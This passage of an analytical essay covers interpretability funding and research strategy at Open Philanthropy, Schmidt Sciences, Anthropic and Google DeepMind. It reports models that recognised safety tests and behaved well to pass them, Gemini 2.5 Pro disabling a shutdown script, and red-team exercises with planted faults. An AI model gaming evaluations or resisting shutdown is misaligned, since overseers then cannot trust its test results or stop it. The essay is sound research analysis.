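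In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he was "significantly more interested and optimistic about mechanistic interpretability" than four years earlier. He did not know whether the methods would keep working if training rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning, but he thought they would still give a valuable early warning.

Open Philanthropy's interest predated the demo, as its 2021 call shows. Anthropic may still have influenced that interest, since Open Philanthropy had asked one of the company's researchers to describe the field.

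The table lists some of the grants that followed. It is not a complete record of the funder's spending on interpretability.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | David Bau, Northeastern University | $562,128 over two years | Interpreting large language models |
| September 2023 | Sam Marks, in Bau's laboratory | $116,072 | A postdoctoral position in mechanistic interpretability |
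| January 2024 | Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, Harvard University | $1,000,000 over two years | Interpretability, controllability and safety |
| 2024 | David Bau, Northeastern University | $1,095,017 over two years | Interpreting large language models |
| September 2024 | Atticus Geiger's research group | $737,000 over two years | Research, course materials and mentoring |
| April 2025 | Christopher Potts, Stanford University | $743,500 | Interpretability research |
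| April 2026 | Sarah Wiegreffe, University of Maryland | $270,000 | Testing whether advanced models stay understandable |

Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions are too short to reveal much about its reasons. It presented Bau's 2022 grant as a continuation of support that began that April. *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) and *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024) also refer to earlier grants. A two-year grant from November 2022 would have been due for renewal in 2024 anyway. But the renewal nearly doubled the laboratory's annual funding, from about $281,000 to $548,000, which could reflect excitement about the field or good work by the laboratory.

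The Harvard grant is more informative because it came before the demo. Longterm Wiki's *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* dates it to January 2024, four months earlier. Open Philanthropy wrote that Wattenberg and Viégas would study how far language models have internal models of their users and of themselves. So the funder was already paying for research on both reading and controlling models.

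Geiger's grant is the first in the table that clearly came after the demo. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* (2024) describes teaching and mentoring as well as research. At $368,500 a year, the grant was smaller than Harvard's $500,000. Potts's grant followed in April 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Both men co-authored AxBench, the January 2025 benchmark on which SAE steering did much worse than prompting. Geiger's grant came too early to be a response to that result, and the description of Potts's grant doesn't mention it. But the money clearly did not go only to researchers who reported good results for steering.

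Open Philanthropy also described two other grants in general terms. It gave Neel Nanda $70,000 for independent research to improve "human understanding of neural networks". It gave EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, $2,642,273 over four years so that Nora Belrose could study interpretability and hire others to help.

### What applicants had to beat in 2025

Open Philanthropy explained itself much more fully when Jake Mendel, Max Nadeau and Peter Favaloro announced a new call for proposals on 6 February 2025, about eight months after the demo. The *Request for Proposals* (2025) set aside roughly $40 million for technical AI safety, to be spent over five months in grants of $50,000 to $5 million.

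The call covered 21 research areas, seven of them under the heading of model transparency. Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 as favourites, but only one of the eight was a transparency area. It was about putting "white-box" techniques, which use a model's weights or internal activity, to practical use. Black-box techniques use only a model's inputs and outputs. The funder wrote that practical applications of interpretability had been limited, and that researchers had found few cases where it outperformed black-box methods.

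Open Philanthropy (2025) cited discouraging evidence on steering. Its detailed criteria described Anthropic's follow-up study, by Durmus and colleagues, as a test of SAE steering for reducing bias that "did not outperform prompt engineering", although the study compared steering with prompting on political answers, not bias. The study still influenced the wording of a $40 million programme, whose criteria for steering work do not mention Golden Gate Claude.

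Open Philanthropy wanted applicants to specify the goal of steering and the data and model access they could use. They then had to test whether any white-box method, alone or combined with black-box methods, did better than the best black-box method available for their task. This is a demanding form of claim 3, because steering that works reliably could still perform worse than a prompt.

The funder also suggested where steering might work better than prompting or fine-tuning. A model sometimes keeps hiding information after being told to be honest, so a better prompt may not help. Other tasks need such long and detailed prompts that changing the model's internal activity might be easier. Some researchers believe that steering generalises better from a few examples than fine-tuning does, and the funder wanted someone to test this. It expected current techniques to fail at many of these tasks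 and offered to support research into why.

A second area was using a model's internal activity to catch misbehaviour as it happens. Open Philanthropy said that, as far as it knew, nobody had yet shown such methods to be useful for realistic oversight. It again asked for comparison with a strong baseline, such as a model fine-tuned to classify the same behaviour. A probe that performs worse than the baseline could still be useful if it catches attempts the baseline misses. Suppose a monitor that reads only the model's output catches 80 of 100 attempts at sabotage, and a probe catches 50. If 10 of the probe's catches are among the 20 that the monitor missed, the two together catch 90. They may also raise more false alarms, which a developer would need to count too.

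The funder was more positive about SAEs as a scientific tool. It called sparse dictionary learning "a significant breakthrough for identifying representations", but said that SAEs leave errors that seem to matter and do not seem to be disappearing, that features may have complicated shapes, and that the method may miss the most basic units. It cited the paper behind Golden Gate Claude as an example of an SAE and as a source for the doubt about whether each feature has one meaning.

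Open Philanthropy therefore wanted proposals that went beyond SAEs, several weeks before Google DeepMind announced that it was reducing its own SAE work. Applicants had to say which weakness of dictionary learning they would address, and small changes that improved a standard score were less likely to be funded. Steering had a modest role in this area, as one way to check that a newly found feature is real. This use treats claim 2 as a scientific test, much as Anthropic's paper had.

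Of the funder's favourite areas, estimating rare failures came closest to a safety guarantee. A developer using only random testing would need about three million trials without a failure to show that a failure occurs less than once in a million requests. The funder hoped that knowledge of a model's internal activity could give an estimate with far fewer trials. But it also pointed to a study by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton in which a black-box technique, importance sampling, did better. Importance sampling tests inputs that are unusually likely to cause the failure, then corrects the estimate for having chosen them.

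### Paying for tools that anyone can use

The Neuronpedia website is the philanthropic project most like Golden Gate Claude. Neuronpedia (2026) lets visitors browse features in many open models and use them to steer the models. It lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, Manifund and Anthropic among its supporters.

The site received its first funding before the demo, when it was a game in which players explained neurons. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that two regrantors, people Manifund trusts to give away a budget, awarded it $2,500 in July 2023. The same regrantors gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who later released widely used software for SAEs. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, so the British government supports this kind of research through its own staff.

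In a later announcement, Neuronpedia said it had received a year of funding from the Long Term Future Fund and had changed its purpose to helping researchers who work with SAEs. The site opened its API in March 2024, two months before Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude to the public.

In *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, a Manifund grant request from after the demo, Neuronpedia's team asked for computing power to make 40 million pages of examples and automatic labels for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. Nanda, whose DeepMind team made Gemma Scope, had suggested the request and expected to fund at least part of it. Austin Chen of Manifund thought the written case was a little thin, but supported the request because the team had a good record and a specific task.

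Both men were paying for a catalogue of features, which supports claims 1 and 2, and neither asked for proof that the features would make a model safer. The catalogue can be worth funding even if SAEs disappoint, since Wu and colleagues relied on Neuronpedia's labels for AxBench. One of the grant's supporters also ran the research it served, so his support doesn't count as an independent endorsement of SAEs.

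Decode's appeal to the general public is more about safety. On a donation page for Neuronpedia and related software, it argues that advanced AI might be naturally friendly to humanity, but that there is no benefit in assuming so. A donor who agrees still has to decide whether cataloguing features is a good way to reduce the risk.

### Schmidt Sciences and deception

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, set a narrower goal for its 2026 pilot programme. It wanted methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer models away from it. The programme offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project, with applications due on 26 May.

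The foundation's reasons for optimism included research on steering, but not Golden Gate Claude. It cited a method that makes models more truthful on unfamiliar kinds of question. It also called supervised probing, which doesn't need a sparse autoencoder, the best current way to detect deception. But it admitted that nobody has a universal deception detector or can reliably steer a model to be completely truthful.

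Schmidt Sciences required applicants to outperform methods that have no access to a model's weights, both in realistic uses and on academic benchmarks. Steering had to change the intended behaviour without unintended consequences, a requirement almost identical to claim 3. Schmidt Sciences also welcomed negative results showing that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering, and it excluded work on improving SAEs that does not measure the effect on monitoring or steering. Eric Schmidt, an investor in Goodfire, stood to gain if interpretability succeeded commercially, but these rules do not favour positive results.

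The foundation defines deception as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. This makes a deception detector hard to evaluate, because checking its answer requires already knowing what the model represents as true.

A contest in Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* may avoid this problem. Red teams compete against blue teams, which have to find deceptive behaviours without knowing in advance what they are. If the red team has created a behaviour deliberately, the judges can know the right answer.

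This is close to the harder test that could persuade a sceptic much more than another demonstration like Golden Gate Claude. It would still fall short of claim 5, because even if a blue team found the hidden behaviour in all of 20 independent models, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate would be about 14 per cent, and that bound would apply only to behaviours like those in the contest.

The table sets the programmes side by side.

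| Programme | Evidence or motivation given | What applicants had to offer | Nearest claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 call | Auditors need to find unexpected problems | Progress towards reverse engineering networks | 4 and 5, as long-term goals |
| 2025 call, practical uses | Few wins over black-box methods | Comparison with the strongest alternatives | 3 |
| 2025 call, finding features | SAEs are a breakthrough with serious faults | A way to tackle a specific fault | 1, 2 and 4 |
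| Manifund's Neuronpedia grants | The team's record and a specific task | Public data and tools | 1 and 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences' 2026 pilot | Probing and some steering for truthfulness | Better results than methods without access to weights | 3, plus detection of deception |

### Does visible research crowd out the rest?

A donor can see the results of some safety research in a minute, while other work, such as an argument about why a future system might resist correction, may take weeks to judge and produce nothing to try out. If donors favour what they can see and understand, interpretability could draw money and researchers away from less visible work, even without anyone believing that Golden Gate Claude was safe.

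Open Philanthropy's documents give the worry some support. It acknowledged that its 21 areas were biased towards subjects its evaluators knew, and it set a high bar for three of them. Two of these, conceptual research on AI risk and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, are hard to demonstrate. But the third was the design of more transparent models, so Open Philanthropy did not simply prefer interpretability.

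A commenter on Mendel's *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) argued that most of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers lack the technical understanding to recognise useful work on the hardest parts of alignment, but made a partial exception for Mendel.

These grantmakers arguably don't depend on demonstrations. Mendel had been a research scientist at Apollo Research, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The 2025 criteria discuss technical papers in detail, including unflattering ones. Seven of the eight favourite areas were outside the model transparency group, and most of those seven concerned attacks, monitoring or misbehaviour. Open Philanthropy had also been funding interpretability since at least 2022.

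Grantmakers' expertise also biases what gets funded. Another grantmaker commented on Mendel's post that the funder would have made fewer grants in interpretability and theory without Mendel, because the commenter knew those subjects much less well. Mendel could evaluate such proposals faster and was more comfortable defending them. He joined around November 2024, several months after the demo, so his arrival is a simple alternative explanation for any increase in interpretability grants after May 2024.

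The team had wanted specialists anyway. *New roles on my team*, by one of the funder's grantmakers, advertised a job for an expert in a subfield, such as interpretability. The funder was giving about $25 million a year to technical safety at the time.

Whether one grant displaces another depends on what is scarce. If the budget is fixed, funding feature research leaves less money for other work. But a Coefficient Giving grantmaker argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that hiring one fewer person usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. If so, interpretability competes with other work mainly for grantmakers' time and for researchers, and an interpretability specialist who joins the grantmaking team adds to that time. The commenter who praised Mendel also thought that many of the researchers he had funded would not otherwise have worked on AI safety,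 though this is only a colleague's impression.

The crowding-out argument applies better to small donors, since few of them can check a technical claim, but they control much less money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Manifund gave about $6 million in 2025 and the Long Term Future Fund about $3 million, and even at these funds experienced people choose most of the grants.

In 2024, a writer at The Algorithmic Bridge made the opposite complaint, that interpretability was underfunded. He noted that it received millions from funders like Open Philanthropy, while companies were spending billions to build larger models. Both complaints could be right, since interpretability could receive too much of a small safety budget and still be tiny compared with the AI industry.

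A yearly breakdown of grants by subject would be the best test of crowding out, but one large award could distort it. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, to Resolution, an organisation that merged with the research group Timaeus. That is more than the funder's technical safety total for 2025, so interpretability's apparent share of funding could depend on how someone classified this grant.

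### Would funders pay for more?

Mendel reported in November 2025 that Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants would grow from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The grantmaking team had tripled over the same period, so grant money per team member rose by only about 17 per cent, and hiring can explain most of the growth. Mendel wanted to expand again in 2026 but gave no target for interpretability.

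The funder's clearest preference was for interpretability research with more practical tests and fewer small refinements of SAEs. One of its later grants funded research on a different sort of transparency. University of Maryland's *Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency* (2026) reports that Wiegreffe will test whether advanced models might learn to bypass the step in which they write out an explanation. The project concerns the reasoning that a model puts into words, so it could succeed without finding any features.

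Schmidt Sciences was more explicit about what would make it spend more, writing that signs of "meaningful progress" in its pilot "may unlock a significantly larger investment". It did not say how much progress would be enough, but applicants knew what their methods had to beat.

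## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: two laboratories' staffing decisions

AI companies fund interpretability mostly by paying their own researchers to work on it. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would spend less time on SAEs. The next month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that his company was "doubling down" on interpretability and urged DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it.

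Staff time is easy to overlook because nobody announces it like a funding round or a grant. DeepMind's update has eight authors, and their team had spent most of 2024 on SAEs. At a hypothetical $1 million per researcher per year in pay and computing, eight researchers would cost $8 million a year, slightly more than Goodfire's seed round.

### Amodei's case for spending more

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei gave Golden Gate Claude as the most memorable example of what researchers can do with a feature they have found. He compared the method to zapping a precise part of someone's brain. His optimism came mostly from newer results. One was research on circuits, which traced how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Another was an exercise in which a red team planted a fault in a model and several blue teams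 looked for it. Multiple blue teams found it, and some made good use of interpretability tools.

The exercise resembles a test that could persuade a sceptic, although it did not require interpretability to succeed where other methods had failed. DeepMind's team later pointed out that, in what appears to be the same exercise, the blue teams' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

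Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, without mentioning that only about 12 million of them worked. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On that estimate, the working features cover about 1 per cent of those concepts.

He conceded that none of this directly showed how interpretability would reduce risk. He wanted a "brain scan", a checkup highly likely to find many kinds of problem, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. He gave Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This was much more ambitious than his forecast elsewhere in the essay, where he bet strongly that interpretability would reliably diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, by 2030 to 2035. He was in a hurry because he thought AI systems equivalent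 to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

In a footnote, Amodei compared interpretability to a hidden exam because a scan of the model independently checks the result of training. A model trained on the scan's output may learn to pass the scan, so he advised developers to be very hesitant about training production models this way. Goodfire's later work against cheating came close to such training. Its experiments don't go against his advice because they used small models, but a customer who applied the technique to a production model would be taking the risk he described. Amodei thanked Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, among others, for comments on the essay.

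Anthropic's founders had made interpretability central to the company from the start, so Golden Gate Claude can't have been what first persuaded Amodei to support it. He used the demo to explain features to people whose time or money he wanted. He encouraged researchers to join the field and mentioned that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups (it joined Goodfire's funding round the same month). He also told competitors that Anthropic would seek a commercial advantage from interpretability, and that they should invest more if they didn't want that to happen.

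### DeepMind's test of harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs could do something useful that simpler methods could not. They chose the task of recognising harmful user requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, because a working detector would clearly be useful and they thought the task would suit SAEs.

They compared two kinds of detector on Gemma 2 9B, the larger of AxBench's two models. An ordinary linear probe works directly on the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$:

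$$s(\mathbf{x}) = u + \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}$$

Training chooses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $u$ that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The SAE version uses only a few features:

$$s_k(\mathbf{x}) = u + \sum_{i \in K} v_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $K$ is a set of $k$ features, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $v_i$ is its weight.

The researchers expected probes limited to a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar prompts. Such probes should have less opportunity than those with many weights to learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

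The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and kept another 1,014 of the same kind for checking. A further 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from different datasets and used jailbreaks absent from the training set. The team also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as counting the words in a dangerous request (in the training set) or repeating one in capital letters (in the unfamiliar set).

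The score in the table is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the lower rows, the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation vector instead of the original. These rows appear to give the loss in AUROC.

| Probe | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
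|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original activity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss when using the public SAE's reconstruction | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss when using an SAE fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar prompts, the ordinary linear probe misranked about one pair in 1,000. With the public SAE's reconstruction, the figure was about one in 20. The reconstruction had lost information that mattered little on familiar prompts but much more on unfamiliar ones.

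Probes built from features had the same weakness. The best single feature could not properly separate the training examples. A probe using around 20 features could, and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar kinds. The team had predicted the opposite. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

The comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs because they had helped to clean the data. One SAE feature separated the two groups very well, but it was responding to question marks, since only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed such spurious differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe benefited too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect this sort of flaw about as well.

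### Why the team changed its priorities

The researchers did not know why the features had failed. "Harmful intent" may mix so many concepts that no small set of features captures it, or the SAE may have missed or blurred the concepts that mattered. The researchers also became less sure that a perfect SAE would beat a linear probe on this task.

Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening but wrote that it would not have changed their plans by itself. They also considered other teams' disappointing results on probing, removing knowledge from models, and steering (citing AxBench). The shortage of successes worried them most. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simple methods.

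Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both the DeepMind update and the Kantamneni study, so the two are not fully independent. However, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that the Kantamneni team "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong alternative for comparison.

Researchers at Anthropic found that SAEs had a small advantage in probes for biology-related misuse when the probes used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt. DeepMind found that this method helped little on its own task, perhaps because the relevant information in Gemma is concentrated at the end of the user's message. SAEs may therefore work better when the warning signs are scattered through a text, although DeepMind's team suspected that a more flexible kind of probe would work equally well.

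The team decided to give basic SAE research lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. It planned instead to study differences between versions of a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. It still considered SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and Smith and Nanda later supervised a project that used them.

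Later research supports the decision to move away from SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and found that the SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of them. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but nobody can run the same check on Claude because its true features are unknown.

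Linear probes have proved less robust than one would expect from the 0.999 figure. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing probes failed to generalise from short prompts to long ones. The DeepMind researchers designed new probes to handle this and tested them on attempts to misuse the model for hacking. Combining the probes with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy while using little compute. These findings shaped the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. DeepMind therefore got a working safeguard within a year from some of the staff time it might have spent on SAEs.

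### A more pragmatic approach

Around the start of December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind described its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Instead, it chose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, found measurable versions of them in current models, and tried the simplest methods first.

The team was critical of its own work in 2024, saying it had spent months improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activity without knowing how much accuracy anyone needed. It granted that the field had cleared some basic hurdles, such as showing that SAEs still worked on frontier models. Golden Gate Claude was part of that achievement.

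In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) called SAEs "pretty great" for suggesting explanations that nobody had expected. But he found that they did worse than linear probes and simple steering when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. He didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024, when Anthropic released its demo. According to MATS's profile *Neel Nanda*, he has grown more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since the middle of that year. The demo excited many outsiders, but it evidently did not stop Nanda, a leading specialist, from losing confidence.

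In one of its own investigations, the team was willing to study a model's behaviour without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. Once they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

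Nanda had already told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he was a "big convert to probes" and wanted a portfolio of methods. In the same interview, according to *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the "robust guarantees" some people want from interpretability. That rules out claim 5 as a goal for interpretability alone. His doubts about Goodfire's work on neurons in October 2026 suggest he had not changed his mind.

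### Steering in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic's most useful publicised steering result after the Golden Gate Claude demo came from a pre-release test. According to DeepMind's team, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero per cent for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

A five-person team led by Jack Lindsey used steering to make the model less aware that it was being tested. Nanda described the method as comparing the model's activity on a prompt like "you're in a test" with its activity on one like "you are talking to a real user", then subtracting the difference while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent. Steering with SAE features did no better than this simple method.

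The audit used steering to correct a misleading test, a safety purpose that Golden Gate Claude never served. This use still depends on claim 3, at least for one concept, because steering must reduce test awareness without itself causing misbehaviour. DeepMind's team raised the possibility that steering could cause misbehaviour but thought it unlikely. Steering equally strongly in unrelated directions would help to check this.

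In 2025 Anthropic also publicised "persona vectors", which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. Its researchers still used steering in this work, but they too computed the directions by contrasting examples instead of training an SAE, the technique behind Anthropic's demo.

By 2026 Anthropic was publicising a way to read models as well as change them. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes natural language autoencoders, in which one module turns an activation vector into an English description and another turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original vector accurately. During the audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers put the model in an invented situation where it could blackmail an engineer. The model refused and did not mention that it might be in a test, but the descriptions of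 its internal activity included the phrase "safety evaluation context".

In ten of 16 evaluations, this method found signs of test recognition more than 5 per cent of the time, though in most evaluations the model seldom mentioned being tested. But accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that the English description is true. The two modules might pass information through wording that a human reader would misinterpret, much as an SAE can reconstruct activity well even when its features are mislabelled.

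These audits gave Anthropic better evidence about its models before release, but it is harder to show that interpretability has changed a release decision. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it only to selected organisations. According to *Claude Mythos*, thezvi's review of the system card published with the model, Anthropic did this because the model could find unknown security flaws in almost any important software. Interpretability evidently had some place in the card, since Astral Codex Ten traces its own list of interpretability techniques back to it, but the most restrictive decision rested on an ability that people can observe from outside the model.

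### How both decisions could be reasonable

The two laboratories disagreed less than their announcements suggested. DeepMind reduced its work on SAEs, while Anthropic promised more work on interpretability in general. Both have since used simple directions to solve safety problems. They differ mainly in what they hope to achieve and how they judge progress.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
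| Decision | More work on interpretability | Less basic research on SAEs, more on specific safety problems |
| Goal | A scan that finds most problems in a model | Useful results within about ten years, preferably sooner |
| Test of progress | Better understanding, with practical tasks as a final check (Lindsey's team) | Practical tasks throughout, with simple methods tried first |
| Claims it depends on | 4, and a weaker form of 5 | 2 and 3 for one concept at a time, plus reliable detection |

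Anthropic's approach depends on claim 4, because a scan that misses most of what the model represents cannot find most problems. It depends on only a weaker form of claim 5, since a scan that finds most problems may still miss the worst one. DeepMind's approach can succeed even if claim 4 never becomes true. DeepMind's harmful intent result is evidence against claim 4 for the SAEs it tested, but it is not evidence against claim 2, because the Golden Gate Bridge feature could work perfectly in a model with no usable feature for harmful intent.

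Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, wrote that the most ambitious version of the field Nanda once hoped for is "probably dead". He described the change as a move from a low chance of an enormous benefit to a high chance of a medium one. Small differences in such estimates can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a complete scan would be worth 100 units of safety, and work on smaller problems would produce an expected 8. A laboratory that gives its team a 10 per cent chance of achieving the scan should try, because it expects 10 units, while one that puts the chance at 3 per cent expects only 3 and should work on the smaller problems.

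The laboratories could agree on every probability and still choose differently. If Anthropic's researchers already give the scan a 10 per cent chance, and DeepMind's help would raise that to 13 per cent, DeepMind would add 3 units by helping and 8 by doing something else. Nanda's team argued in these terms, calling ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several and recommending that the *next* researcher take the pragmatic approach.

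Money already spent is a poor reason to continue, but Anthropic can reasonably use the tools and specialists it already has because they make the next project cheaper. DeepMind's team accepted this point and wrote that a complicated tool should be standard for anyone who already has it. DeepMind had also built a large public collection of SAEs, but its experts still decided to move on after discouraging results from tests that their expertise had made easier to run.

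### What each side says to the other

Amodei appealed to DeepMind a month after its update on SAEs, but he did not discuss the negative results or linear probes. He argued that the field had moved from single features to circuits, and that progress needed the whole scientific community. This only partly answers DeepMind's doubts, because circuits made from SAE features miss whatever those features miss, and DeepMind's team thought related techniques were also unlikely to transform the field soon.

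Lindsey replied to DeepMind's team that practical tasks are useful as a final check but not especially helpful along the way, and that he was wary of focusing on them too much. His group prefers to follow its curiosity about a behaviour until it understands what is happening. The DeepMind researchers praised the results and accepted that this freedom suited his team, but did not expect it to suit most of their readers.

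A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more strongly. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance what their discoveries would be good for, and thought a ten-year limit would steer people away from important science. Nanda's team conceded that they might be missing breakthroughs and that they disagreed among themselves about how much to worry. They answered "Maybe?" to the charge of giving up, and explained that they had given up on complete reverse engineering but not on making AI safe. They also denied that they had changed course to prove their usefulness to Google.

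The strongest argument for continuing with methods like SAEs is that a linear probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, and nobody can supply these for a danger nobody has imagined. DeepMind's team agrees that SAEs are good at unexpected discoveries, so the remaining disagreement is about how many researchers should work on them for that benefit.

A more practical dispute is whether researchers can rely on a model's written reasoning. DeepMind solved its shutdown puzzle by reading what Gemini wrote. Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 suggests that a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing, in which case DeepMind's simplest method would miss it. If such omissions are common and matter for safety, Anthropic's investment in reading internal activity looks much better. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two camps, agreeing with the pragmatic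 side that ideas need to be checked against real behaviour but arguing that both sides miss something.

### Where the 2027 target stands

On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) reported in its public roadmap for safety work that interpretability had become "an important part" of how it assesses alignment. This is progress from April 2025, when Amodei said the company had begun to experiment with such uses. But interpretability could still miss many problems.

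Another goal on the roadmap shows what clearer evidence would look like. Anthropic had promised to build a world-class internal team for attacking its own safeguards by 1 January 2027. The team's test was to find more substantial weaknesses than the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it completed this goal on 6 October. Across eight questions and three generations of safeguards, the internal effort beat the best outside entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other.

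Amodei attached no such test to "reliably detect most model problems". One possible test would be to plant 50 different faults in models and ask investigators to find them using interpretability. If they found 40, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their success rate would be about 67 to 89 per cent, which would satisfy "most" for planted faults. Anthropic would also need to count false alarms and show that natural faults are no harder to find than planted ones.

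Other statements from 2026 give little reason to think the target has been met. In the documents for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. The warning is only weak evidence about interpretability, because companies describe risks pessimistically in such documents and it concerns monitoring in general. Hyperdimensional also quotes an earlier warning from Anthropic's Chris Olah that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

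The target's deadline is unclear. If "by 2027" means before the year begins, Anthropic had about ten weeks left when it updated its roadmap and had not publicly shown that it could reliably detect most problems. If it means by the end of 2027, the company has another year, but that deadline is still at least two years earlier than the date Amodei said he would bet on.
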